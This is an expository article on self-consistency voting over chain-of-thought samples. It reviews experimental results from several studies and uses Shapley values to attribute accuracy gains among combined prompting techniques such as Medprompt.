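Suppose a model answers in a single token. Greedy decoding returns the most probable answer. Over many samples, that answer is also the most common one, so the majority vote converges on it and gains nothing over a single greedy pass. Changing the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random, doesn't help because it leaves the answers' probabilities in the same order.

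With a chain of thought, the likeliest output need not contain the likeliest answer. Many different chains can end in the same answer, and the probability of that answer is the total over all of them:

P(a) = Σ P(r, a), summed over every chain r that ends in a

An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning chains that lead to it. Greedy decoding follows only one chain. A vote over many samples estimates the sum, because chains are sampled in proportion to their probability. Wang and colleagues define self-consistency this way, as marginalizing over the reasoning.

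The table applies this to the cycling problem from their paper, where the right answer is 25 miles and the greedy chain ended in 40. The probabilities are invented.

| Chain | Probability | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 40 (wrong) |
| B | 0.20 | 25 |
| C | 0.20 | 25 |
| D | 0.15 | 25 |
| All others | 0.15 | Various wrong answers |

Greedy decoding is always wrong if it follows chain A, the most likely chain. But the correct answer, 25, has a total probability of 0.55, compared with 0.30 for 40, so a single random sample is right 55% of the time. If the other wrong answers are all different, a vote over five samples is right about 73% of the time, and a vote over 40 samples about 96%.

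Voting can still improve direct answers that take more than one token. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit, and its answer is 25 with probability 0.45 and 40, 45 or 48 with probability about 0.18 each. Greedy decoding starts with 4, because the three answers that begin with 4 have a combined probability of 0.55, and so ends on one of them, while a vote picks 25. A vote can also combine different spellings of one answer, such as 0.5 and 1/2, if the vote counter treats them as equal. These effects are probably small for short answers.

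### Greedy decoding or a random sample as the baseline

Voting does beat a single random sample, even without reasoning. Suppose a model answers the cycling problem directly, with probability 0.40 for 25, 0.30 for 40 and the rest spread thinly over other numbers. One random sample is right 40% of the time, and a vote over many samples is right almost every time. Greedy decoding is right every time and needs only one pass. A study would therefore measure a gain from voting of nearly 60 points on this question if its baseline were a random sample, but no gain if its baseline were greedy decoding.

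The gain from voting depends on the baseline for chains of thought too. Wang and colleagues tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, on the algebra problems of AQuA. It scored 23.6% with a greedy chain, 19.7% with a single sampled chain, and 25.3% with a vote over ten samples. The vote therefore gained 1.7 points over the greedy chain and 5.6 over the single sampled chain.

More samples make the vote more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that the right answer can win without a majority. A probability of 0.3 is enough if the wrong answers are scattered. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 0.4, a single sample is right 30% of the time and a vote over very many samples is almost never right. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered the accuracy of two small models on 56.6%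 and 65.7% of the GPQA Diamond science questions. Voting can still raise average accuracy if it gains more on the other questions than it loses on these.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) found a case where voting over sampled chains of thought did not reliably improve on greedy decoding. The model had to write five-step logical proofs about fictional categories. The researchers sampled 40 proofs, grouped them by meaning, added up a measure of probability within each group, and chose the proof with the highest total. The share of valid proofs was 0.56, against 0.545 for greedy decoding, but the difference is not reliable with only 100 examples. When the model went wrong, the incorrect proof usually had a higher total than the correct one, so this method could not fix the error.

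### What the 2022 experiments showed

Wang and colleagues found that voting greatly improved chain-of-thought accuracy in the models of the time. The table shows their GSM8K results for two Google models, with shares of headroom calculated from their figures.

| Model and prompt | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 chains | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, worked demonstrations | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 points | 41% |
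| PaLM 540B, instruction only | 43.0% | 69.2% | 26.2 points | 46% |
| LaMDA 137B, worked demonstrations | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 points | 13% |
| LaMDA 137B, equations only | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.5 points | 2% |

The last row comes closest to testing whether voting needs full reasoning. When the model wrote only an equation before its answer, voting added 1.5 points instead of 10.6. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to equations being short, which leaves less room for the samples to vary. Low accuracy may also have contributed, since voting can't select the right answer if the model almost never produces it. For example, UL2 got none of the four-letter joining problems right with either one chain or 40.

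In the first two rows, worked examples added 13.5 points to a single PaLM chain but only 5.2 points to a vote, an interaction of −8.3 points. The standard error of that interaction would be about 2.6 points even if every condition had used different questions. Worked examples also helped a vote less in relative terms, cutting its error rate by 17%, compared with 24% for a single chain. Some of the mistakes that worked examples prevent in a single chain apparently vary enough between chains for a vote to remove them without examples.

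Using 40 times as much computation helps little unless the chains differ in useful ways. Wang and colleagues also put the demonstrations in 40 different orders, generated one greedy chain for each order and took a vote. This raised LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to only 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%. Reordering the demonstrations evidently produced less useful variety than sampling did.

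Another of their experiments is consistent with the idea that a vote already adds up probabilities. Weighting each PaLM chain's vote by the chain's raw probability lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 59.9%, not far above greedy decoding's 56.5%. Likely chains are already sampled more often, so this weighting counts probability twice, and a few very likely chains can dominate the total.

### When a single chain hurts and a vote helps

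PaLM was tested on e-SNLI, RTE and ANLI, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, and on BoolQ and HotpotQA, which ask factual questions. On some of these tasks, it did worse with one chain of thought than with a direct answer, but voting over the answers from several chains reversed the loss.

| Task | Direct answer | One chain | Vote over chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
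| RTE | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| ANLI, first round | 69.1% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| BoolQ | 71.3% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| HotpotQA | 27.1% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The table has no column for a vote over direct answers, so it can't show the interaction. For e-SNLI, where the answer is one of three labels, the derivation above suggests that such a vote would leave accuracy at about 85.8% if the direct answers came from greedy decoding. The interaction would then be (88.4 − 81.0) − (85.8 − 85.8) = +7.4 points. A chain of thought would lower accuracy by 4.8 points without a vote and raise it by 2.6 points with one. This reversal would count as an interaction on any scale, but it depends on a predicted accuracy for the direct-answer vote, which the experiment didn't measure.

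### Voting without asking for reasoning

*Improving reasoning with inference-time scaling*, a chapter of Sebastian Raschka's book *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)*, tested a small base model on the 500 problems of MATH-500 with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and in each case with and without self-consistency. A later chapter, *Distilling reasoning models for efficient reasoning*, identifies the model as Qwen3 0.6B. The plain prompt posed the problem and asked for a final answer, and the chain-of-thought prompt added "Explain step by step."

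| Prompt | Greedy | One sample | Vote over 10 | Gain over greedy | Gain over one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 15.2% | 17.8% | 31.6% | 16.4 points | 13.8 points |
| "Explain step by step" | 40.6% | 33.4% | 52.0% | 11.4 points | 18.6 points |
| Interaction | | | | −5.0 points | +4.8 points |

The gains from voting and from the instruction seem to overlap when the baseline is greedy decoding, but each technique seems to strengthen the other when the baseline is one random sample. The results differ because a random sample was slightly more accurate than greedy decoding without the instruction but 7 points less accurate with it. Neither interaction is reliable, since each would have a standard error of about 4 points if the conditions used separate problems. Voting cut greedy decoding's error rate by 19%, with or without the instruction.

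*Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports an overall improvement from about 15% to around 52%. This combines the effects of the instruction and the vote, and the grid shows that how much each seems to add depends on which is applied first and on the baseline.

The gain of 16.4 points without the instruction doesn't refute the prediction that voting can't improve direct answers, because the model often reasoned without being asked. In an example with the equation ½(3x − 9) = x + 37, five samples without the instruction gave 83, 22, 54, 83 and 61. The vote correctly chose 83, and in one of the two samples that gave this answer, the model began by writing that it would solve the equation step by step. Run times suggest that such unprompted reasoning was common. Greedy decoding took 10 minutes for all 500 problems, while sampling one answer per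 problem took 31 minutes because the model sometimes wrote longer responses. Sampling therefore changed how much the model reasoned as well as which answer it chose.

*When is the consistent prediction likely to be a correct prediction?* (2024) examined voting over such unrequested reasoning. Agreement between answers was a better sign of correctness when the answers came from longer responses, where chains of thought appeared unprompted. Voting over these longer responses reached 86% of the performance of voting over requested chains of thought on two mathematics benchmarks. Voting therefore doesn't depend on an instruction to reason, but the result fits the theory that it depends on the responses containing reasoning.

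A cleaner test would force direct answers and compare a vote over sampled answers with greedy decoding. It would also report the accuracy of a single sample, to show how much of any gain only recovers accuracy lost by sampling. Neither Raschka's grid nor the 2024 study forced direct answers.

### The same model with its reasoning mode on and off

Althoubi tested whether voting helps less once a model reasons at length. The study ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, which changes nothing else about the model. It also ran two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two ordinary Gemma 3 models. In each of these eight settings, the model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times each, giving 74,944 samples in total. The baseline was one random sample, not greedy decoding.

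The results for MATH-500 were as follows. The last two rows average the four reasoning settings and the four others.

| Model | One sample | Vote over 8 | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 points | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 points | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 points | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 points | 30% |
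| Reasoning, average | 95.7% | 96.8% | 1.1 points | 25.0% |
| Others, average | 86.3% | 89.8% | 3.5 points | 24.9% |

Althoubi withdrew the claim based on the threefold difference in percentage points because the gains were almost identical as shares of the room left for improvement. The shares were also almost identical within each Qwen3 pair, where differences in training or size can't explain the result.

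The two groups match to a tenth of a point partly by luck, because the reasoning models' gains come from few questions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B missed 26 problems, and voting corrected a net 8 of them. The baseline is also noisy because it uses only one answer per problem. Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% on that baseline but averaged 95.7% over all eight answers, and using the average would cut its gain from 1.6 points to 0.7. Recalculating every gain from these averages shifts individual models considerably, but the two groups remain close, with gains of 21% of headroom for the reasoning models and 23% for the others.

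Across the other four benchmarks, the order reversed, with reasoning models gaining 3.9 points from voting and non-reasoning models 3.7, or 16.3% and 9.1% of headroom. Althoubi calls MATH-500 "in domain" because the study fitted some confidence measures on it, but a plain vote requires no fitting, so the reversal reflects differences between the benchmarks. Voting added 9.2 points for reasoning models and 4.7 for non-reasoning models on AIME competition problems, and 5.3 and 3.5 on GPQA Diamond. On AMC and MMLU-Pro, the non-reasoning models gained more.

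The AIME result shows a weakness of the headroom scale. Without the reasoning mode, the models solved only 19 to 24% of these problems, and the two Qwen3 models got fewer than half their samples right on about 79% of them. Headroom includes problems that a model never solves, which voting cannot fix. Voting may therefore gain only a small share of the headroom because the right answer is missing from the samples, not because voting fails to select it.

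For the Qwen3 pairs alone, voting added 2.8 points with reasoning on and 4.6 with it off, averaged over all five benchmarks, which is an interaction of −1.8 points. As a share of headroom, calculated from the accuracies in the study, voting gained more with reasoning on (about 20%) than with it off (about 16%). The combined gain is therefore less than the sum of the separate gains only when measured in percentage points.

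### Fewer mistakes, but more agreement among them

Voting works best when wrong answers scatter. To measure how much they do, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, chosen at random, would match. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this probability is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the wrong answers

If four of eight samples on the apples problem are wrong and answer 29, 29, 29 and 3, C is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. If the four wrong answers all differ, C is 0.

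| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. To check whether this was merely because a reasoning model fails on fewer, harder questions, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both settings produced at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such questions, but the other nine showed the same pattern. The evidence is mainly this consistency, since several of the individual differences could be due to chance. The ten comparisons also come from only two models.

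By itself, this would make voting less useful for reasoning models. But reasoning also left fewer questions on which a wrong answer could win the vote. When most samples are right, the right answer wins however the wrong answers are distributed. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half the samples were right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, these made up 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio ranged from 1.4 on GPQA Diamond to 6.5 on AMC.

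This count includes questions on which every sample was wrong, so voting could not have found the right answer. Among questions with one to three correct samples out of eight, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. A lower rate for reasoning models is what one would expect if matching mistakes make voting harder, but the difference is not statistically significant.

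These low rates also show that voting rarely helped on questions the model usually got wrong. The gain came mostly from questions that the model usually answered correctly but could get wrong in any one sample. The model might also have answered many of these correctly with greedy decoding. Because Althoubi used a random sample as the baseline, the study can't show how much voting would add to a greedy chain.

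Even with the reasoning mode off, the models wrote visible worked solutions rather than direct answers. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,200 tokens per answer and Qwen3-32B averaged 878, compared with 5,251 and 4,376 with reasoning on. On AIME, their answers with reasoning off averaged 5,005 and 3,124 tokens. These solutions are much longer than the chains that Wang and colleagues voted over. The study therefore compares voting over long reasoning with voting over shorter reasoning, and does not test the prediction about direct answers.

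### Agreement is an imperfect sign of confidence

If reasoning makes mistakes more consistent, agreement between samples should be a weaker sign that an answer is right. Althoubi found a small effect of this kind. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, a correct sample from Qwen3-8B had more agreement with other samples than an incorrect one did about 87% of the time with reasoning off and 81% with it on, where chance is 50%. The average over all eight settings didn't show this effect, so it may be specific to Qwen3.

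Samples can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of a vote from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement had come from a preference for options in certain positions, and voting does not correct a mistake that the samples share.

Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, across eight model settings and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote, and the weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5% of decisions. Wang and colleagues got a similar result in 2022 when they weighted PaLM's chains by their probability, adjusted for length. The weighted vote scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote.

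### Voting on recent reasoning models

Voting still helped the first reasoning models on hard problems. *Reasoning & test-time compute* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 74% on AIME 2024 with one sample and 83% with a vote over 64 samples. Voting eliminated about a third of the errors, but on a 30-problem competition that is fewer than three more problems solved.

Later models made few errors on easier benchmarks, so voting had little to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one chain of thought, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA with 20 chains. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at about ten chains and declined slightly beyond 15.

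Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful and can even add errors when a model already solves most problems. The point about waste is fair, since Pro used about 15 times as many tokens to gain 1.6 points. But that gain also removed 80% of the remaining mistakes, although there were few to remove. Mistakes fell from 10 to 2 if Pro answered all 500 problems, or from 5 to 1 if it answered 250, as Flash-Lite did. The evidence that voting adds errors is even weaker, because each of 250 questions is worth 0.4 points and a slight decline could come from one or two answers.

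The experiment also used a second model call, rather than a plain vote, to read all the chains and pick the most consistent answer. That call could make mistakes, so any decline with more chains might come from this step rather than from the samples.

The most striking report of harm is Mehta's *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), which tested four models from late 2025 on 100 GSM8K problems. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

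| Model | One sample | Vote over 5 | Vote over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% (69–85) | 74.3% (65–83) | 74.3% (65–82) |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% (69–86) | 90% (84–95) | 86% (79–92) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% (73–88) | 86% (79–92) | 83% (75–90) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% (95–100) | 99% (97–100) | 98% (95–100) |

The drop for Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.581). The 12-point gain for GPT-5.2 with five samples has a p-value of 0.031, but Mehta ran eight such tests and did not correct for multiple comparisons. With 20 samples, the gain shrank to 8 points and was no longer significant. The study is too small to show that voting harms one model and helps another.

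Mehta suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 overthinks, second-guessing correct answers when it has to produce several chains. But the model generates each chain independently, without access to the others, so this can't be how voting lowers accuracy. Voting can do worse than a single sample only by chance, or if a wrong answer is more common than the right one on enough questions.

Mehta's scores suggest a measurement problem. Claude Opus 4.5's 78% on grade-school problems is suspiciously low, given that it solved 90.6% of much harder competition problems when Greenblatt let it reason. Mehta capped each answer at 1,024 tokens and, when the software found no clearly marked answer, took the last number in the response, so a cut-off solution could count as wrong. Some results were also probably missing, because 74.3% of 100 problems isn't a whole number.

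Mehta also recorded how often an answer reached by a chain of thought differed from the model's direct answer to the same problem. This rate should not depend on how many other chains the model generates. For GPT-5.2 it stayed between 50% and 54%, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 27% with one sample to 89% with five, then fell to 66% with 20. Something other than the number of samples must have changed between the Claude runs, so that model's accuracy figures are a poor basis for advice about voting.

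Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, studied voting with five reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks. They cut each chain off partway, had the model rewrite the rest, and checked whether it reached the same answer. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones. When they gave reproducible answers more weight, the vote matched the accuracy at which a plain vote levels off, but used a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens and up to 21 times fewer.

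Iwase and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Althoubi's failure to improve on a plain vote. Althoubi derived the weights from existing samples and compared the methods with the number of samples fixed at eight. Iwase and colleagues generated new text to test each chain, and they report needing less computation to reach a given accuracy. A wrong answer that a model reproduces reliably would still pass their test, so the method is most useful when the model doesn't repeat its mistakes consistently.

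## When several techniques are combined, how much of the gain belongs to each?

Researchers often combine demonstrations, chain of thought and voting in one system. They usually add the techniques one at a time and report how much accuracy rises at each step. These increases depend on the order in which the techniques are added, so they don't isolate each technique's contribution.

The order in which techniques are added affects their credit most clearly when they overlap completely. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a paper on explaining investment returns, gives an example with two features. The first one added gets credit for the whole gain and the second gets none. Swapping them reverses the credit, although the final system is the same.

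### Three techniques, six orders

Three techniques can be on or off in eight combinations. The accuracies below are invented.

| Techniques in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Demonstrations | 48% |
| Chain of thought | 60% |
| Voting | 40% |
| Demonstrations and chain of thought | 64% |
| Demonstrations and voting | 48% |
| Chain of thought and voting | 72% |
| All three | 74% |

Voting adds nothing to direct answers here, as theory predicts for very short answers when the baseline is greedy decoding.

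The three techniques together add 34 points. If a researcher adds demonstrations first, then a chain of thought, then voting, accuracy rises from 40% to 48%, 64% and 74%, so the techniques get credit for 8, 16 and 10 points. In the reverse order, accuracy stays at 40%, then rises to 72% and 74%, so voting gets no credit, chain of thought gets 32 points and demonstrations get 2.

Removing one technique at a time from the full system gives different figures again. Accuracy falls by 2 points without demonstrations, 26 without a chain of thought and 10 without voting. These losses total 38 points, more than the whole gain, mainly because removing the chain of thought also makes voting useless, so the points that need both techniques are counted twice. Adding each technique alone to the bare prompt gives gains of 8, 20 and 0 points, respectively. These total only 28 points, less than the whole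 gain, because they leave out the points that need both chain of thought and voting.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value averages a technique's gain over every order in which the techniques could be added, so the result does not depend on any one order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the winnings of a group of cooperating players.

| Order of adding | Demonstrations | Chain of thought | Voting |
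|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, chain of thought, voting | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Demonstrations, voting, chain of thought | 8 | 26 | 0 |
| Chain of thought, demonstrations, voting | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Chain of thought, voting, demonstrations | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Voting, demonstrations, chain of thought | 8 | 26 | 0 |
| Voting, chain of thought, demonstrations | 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.3 | 23.3 | 5.3 |

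The same calculation works without listing the orders. For technique i among n techniques, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)], summed over every combination S that lacks i

Here s is the number of techniques in S, and v is the accuracy. With three techniques, the gain from adding a technique to no others has weight 1/3, the gain from adding it to each single other technique has weight 1/6, and the gain from adding it to both others has weight 1/3. For voting, that gives 0/3 + 0/6 + 12/6 + 10/3 = 5.3 points.

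The Shapley value is the only method of dividing credit that has all four properties listed in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021). The credits add up to the total gain. Two techniques that contribute equally to every combination get equal credit, and a technique that never changes the result gets none. A technique's credit for the sum of two benchmark scores is the sum of its credits for each score.

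### When one technique needs another

In the example, demonstrations and voting both have a Shapley value of 5.3 points, but their gains depend on the other techniques in different ways. Demonstrations add 8 points to direct answers but only 2 to a system that already reasons and votes. Voting adds nothing to direct answers and 10 to 12 points to chains of thought.

Demonstrations and voting tie because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the techniques involved. Alone, demonstrations add 8 points, chain of thought adds 20 and voting adds 0. Combining chain of thought with voting adds another 12 points, combining demonstrations with chain of thought subtracts 4, and combining all three subtracts another 2. Voting gets half of 12 minus a third of 2, or 5.3 points. Demonstrations get 8 minus half of 4 minus a third of 2, which is also 5.3.

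The equal split is a convention about fairness that can't be tested against the accuracies. One could equally credit all 12 points to voting because it was added last, or to chain of thought because voting is useless without it. Someone deciding whether to add voting to a particular system needs to know the gain over that system, which may be 0 or 12 points but is never 5.3.

Shapley values also depend on what replaces a technique when it is turned off. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) measured how much the parts of an agent, a system that plans and acts in several steps, improved when different language models replaced a default model. Using a different default changed the values, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

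The method soon requires many tests, since five techniques have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, were able to test 8,192 prompts by using a single question, "3+2=". They included or left out each of ten demonstrations, varied the instruction, and measured the probability of the token "5" instead of generating full answers. The separate effects of the prompt's parts, added together, explained 72% of the variation for one model and 77% for the other. Since this measurement has no sampling noise, most of the rest presumably comes from interactions between the parts.

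### Medprompt: a real list of gains

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined all three techniques in a method called Medprompt and used it with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on medical exams. Their ablation used MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Medprompt first has GPT-4 write a chain of thought for each question in a training set, and discards the chains that end in a wrong answer. For each exam question, it then finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their chains of thought. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with a new chain of thought and a different order of answer options each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer. Shuffling the options counters the model's tendency to favor certain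 positions.

The accuracies below come from Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, a summary of the work. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Step | Accuracy | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | – | – |
| Add random demonstrations | 83.9% | 2.2 points | 12% |
| Add chains of thought written by GPT-4 | 87.3% | 3.4 points | 21% |
| Use similar demonstrations instead of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 points | 9% |
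| Add a vote over shuffled options | 90.2% | 1.8 points | 16% |

The paper attributes 2.2 points to voting, but the accuracies imply 1.8. The gain from choosing similar demonstrations is uncertain because its standard error would be about 1.3 points if the two conditions used separate questions.

If random and similar demonstrations count as one technique, the list covers four of the eight combinations. It omits chain of thought alone, voting alone, those two together without demonstrations, and demonstrations with voting but no chain of thought. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that the order affects the figures and that they chose it subjectively. They left Shapley values to future work because they would require many extra tests.

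The missing results are hard to guess. Ordinary voting should add little to one-letter direct answers, but Medprompt shuffles the options for each vote. That could correct a preference for option A, for example, even if the model writes no reasoning. Medprompt might therefore gain some of the 1.8 points without a chain of thought.

Chain of thought was credited with the largest share of the gain, 3.4 points, but its benefit depended on who wrote the reasoning in the examples. In a separate test with five fixed demonstrations and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own chains of thought and 83.8% with chains written by medical experts. The second score nearly matches the 83.9% in the table for random demonstrations without reasoning. The comparison is rough because the demonstrations differed, but it suggests that the 3.4 points came from GPT-4's longer, more detailed chains rather than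 from written reasoning in general.

More computation helped only a little further. Increasing the demonstrations from five to 20 and the votes from five to 11 raised accuracy by 0.4 points to 90.6%, or about five more correct answers.

### Some of the missing combinations, on a smaller model

*Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission, tested parts of Medprompt on Llama 3.1 8B, including chain of thought without demonstrations.

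| MedQA accuracy | No demonstrations | Five random demonstrations | Gain from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.4% | 41.7% | −5.7 points |
| Chain of thought | 64.0% | 60.7% | −3.3 points |

Chain of thought is credited with 16.6 points if it is added first and 19.1 if it is added second. The Shapley values are +17.9 points for chain of thought and −4.5 for demonstrations. Listing the techniques in Medprompt's order would have made both the gain and the loss look larger.

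The interaction is +2.4 points, but it's unclear how reliable that is, because the paper refers both to MedQA's test set of 1,273 questions and to a full dataset of more than 14,000. If each condition used different questions, the standard error would be about 2.7 points with 1,273 questions per condition and 0.8 with 14,000.

Demonstrations helped GPT-4 but hurt Llama, so the missing GPT-4 results can't be inferred from this experiment. Llama did gain a similar amount from voting. On a subset of 500 questions, without any demonstrations, voting over five shuffled versions of each question raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 62.8% to 64.8%, a difference of only ten questions.

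### The same techniques on o1-preview

A year after Medprompt, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested its parts on o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model. Without demonstrations or voting, o1-preview scored 94.9% on MedQA, well above GPT-4 with all of Medprompt. The table below shows changes in percentage points, taken from Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*. The last column is a simple average over six sets of medical questions.

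| Change from the basic prompt | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five random demonstrations | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Five similar demonstrations | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Vote over 5 answers | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Vote over 15 answers | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Detailed description of the task | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Detailed description and vote over 15 answers | +1.1 | +1.5 |

Demonstrations had helped in Medprompt, but with o1-preview they slightly lowered accuracy on average, though they raised it on the Japanese medical licensing exam. Voting over 15 answers helped on every benchmark. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because Medprompt's demonstrations contained worked reasoning, while the prompt template for o1-preview seems to have had room only for answers. The o1-preview study also never combined demonstrations with voting, so it doesn't show whether voting would have made up for the harm from demonstrations.

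It did test one pair of techniques in all four combinations. A detailed task description added 0.6 points on average alone, but less than 0.1 when combined with a vote over 15 answers. The interaction was about −0.5 points on average and negative on all six benchmarks. If the gains were listed in sequence starting with the description, the full 0.6 points would be attributed to it, even though voting could have provided almost all of that gain.

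Some of the gain attributed to o1-preview itself may come from voting. The paper's main table lists a zero-shot score of 96.0% on MedQA. That equals the 94.9% baseline plus the 1.1 points gained from 15 votes, and Microsoft describes the results in a similar chart as a zero-shot "ensemble", its word for voting. If the 96.0% score does include voting, about 1.1 points of the 5.8-point lead over GPT-4 with Medprompt came from the 15 votes.

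The techniques differed greatly in cost. At October 2024 prices, answering all 1,273 questions cost about $5 with GPT-4o and a few demonstrations (88% accuracy), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with a vote over five o1-preview answers (96%, after rounding). Medprompt's additional correct answers cost about 90 cents each. A single o1-preview answer per question cost roughly $100 for the full set, so voting added about $400 for nine more correct answers, or around $45 each.

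### Later tests of combined techniques

*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested Medprompt on 36 clinical cases using GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's reasoning mode off. About 30% of the cases supplied the demonstrations. Medprompt raised GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's by 17.9 points and Gemini's by 13.5 points. It lowered GPT-4o's score for listing possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%.

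Few of the differences were statistically significant. The score was the share of the correct options that a model selected, so selecting more options could raise it. The study compared random with similar demonstrations but otherwise tested only the complete method against a basic prompt, so it can't show which part of the method helped with choosing tests or hurt with diagnoses.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five agent components: tool use, a structured reasoning format, self-reflection, memory and planning. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's words match the reference. For Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, the Shapley values, which divide the total change in score among the components, were +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning.

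The effect of adding reasoning varies widely around its average. In Liu's full results, the reasoning format lowered the score by 0.067 when added to tool use alone, and raised it by 0.094 when tool use, planning and reflection were already present. It lowered the score in 5 of the 16 settings. But these figures come from one run per combination. Over ten runs, the loss from adding reasoning to tool use shrank to 0.018 and was not statistically significant, so part of the range is noise.

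Liu also found that the five separate effects, added together, explained 91.6% of the variation between combinations, and concluded that the components can mostly be judged independently. That conclusion is too strong, because tool use alone explains about 86% of the variation, by a calculation from the published scores, so interactions among the other four could have little effect on the total. Much of the gain credited to tool use may not come from the tools, since, as Liu points out, only the prompts with tool use told the model how to submit an answer.

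The best combination reached 43% on GSM8K, whereas Llama 3.1 8B scored about 86% when Cheng and colleagues told it to reason step by step. The agent format apparently lowered the model's accuracy, so the share of the gain credited to each component may not apply to a better system. On HotpotQA, the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components, which left almost no gain to divide among the other four.

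## Which prompting technique wins when all get the same budget?

Some prompting techniques call the model many times for each question, for example to criticize and rewrite its answer or to run a debate between copies of it. Their inventors have often compared them with a single chain of thought, which uses far fewer tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives typical figures for a math problem: 300 tokens for one chain, 1,600 for three rounds of self-criticism and 2,500 for a debate between three copies of the model. Those 2,500 tokens would also be enough for eight independent chains and a vote. A fair test therefore compares an elaborate technique with plain chain of thought plus voting, using the same number of tokens for each.

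These are the main techniques that researchers have compared this way.

| Technique | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | Writes a plan, then follows it |
| Least-to-most | Splits the question into simpler ones and answers them in order |
| Step-back prompting | States the relevant principles, then solves the problem |
| Self-Refine | Answers, criticizes the answer and rewrites it, often several times |
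| Reflexion | Judges its own answer and, if it seems wrong, reflects on the mistake and tries again |
| Best-of-N | Writes N answers, then picks the best one |
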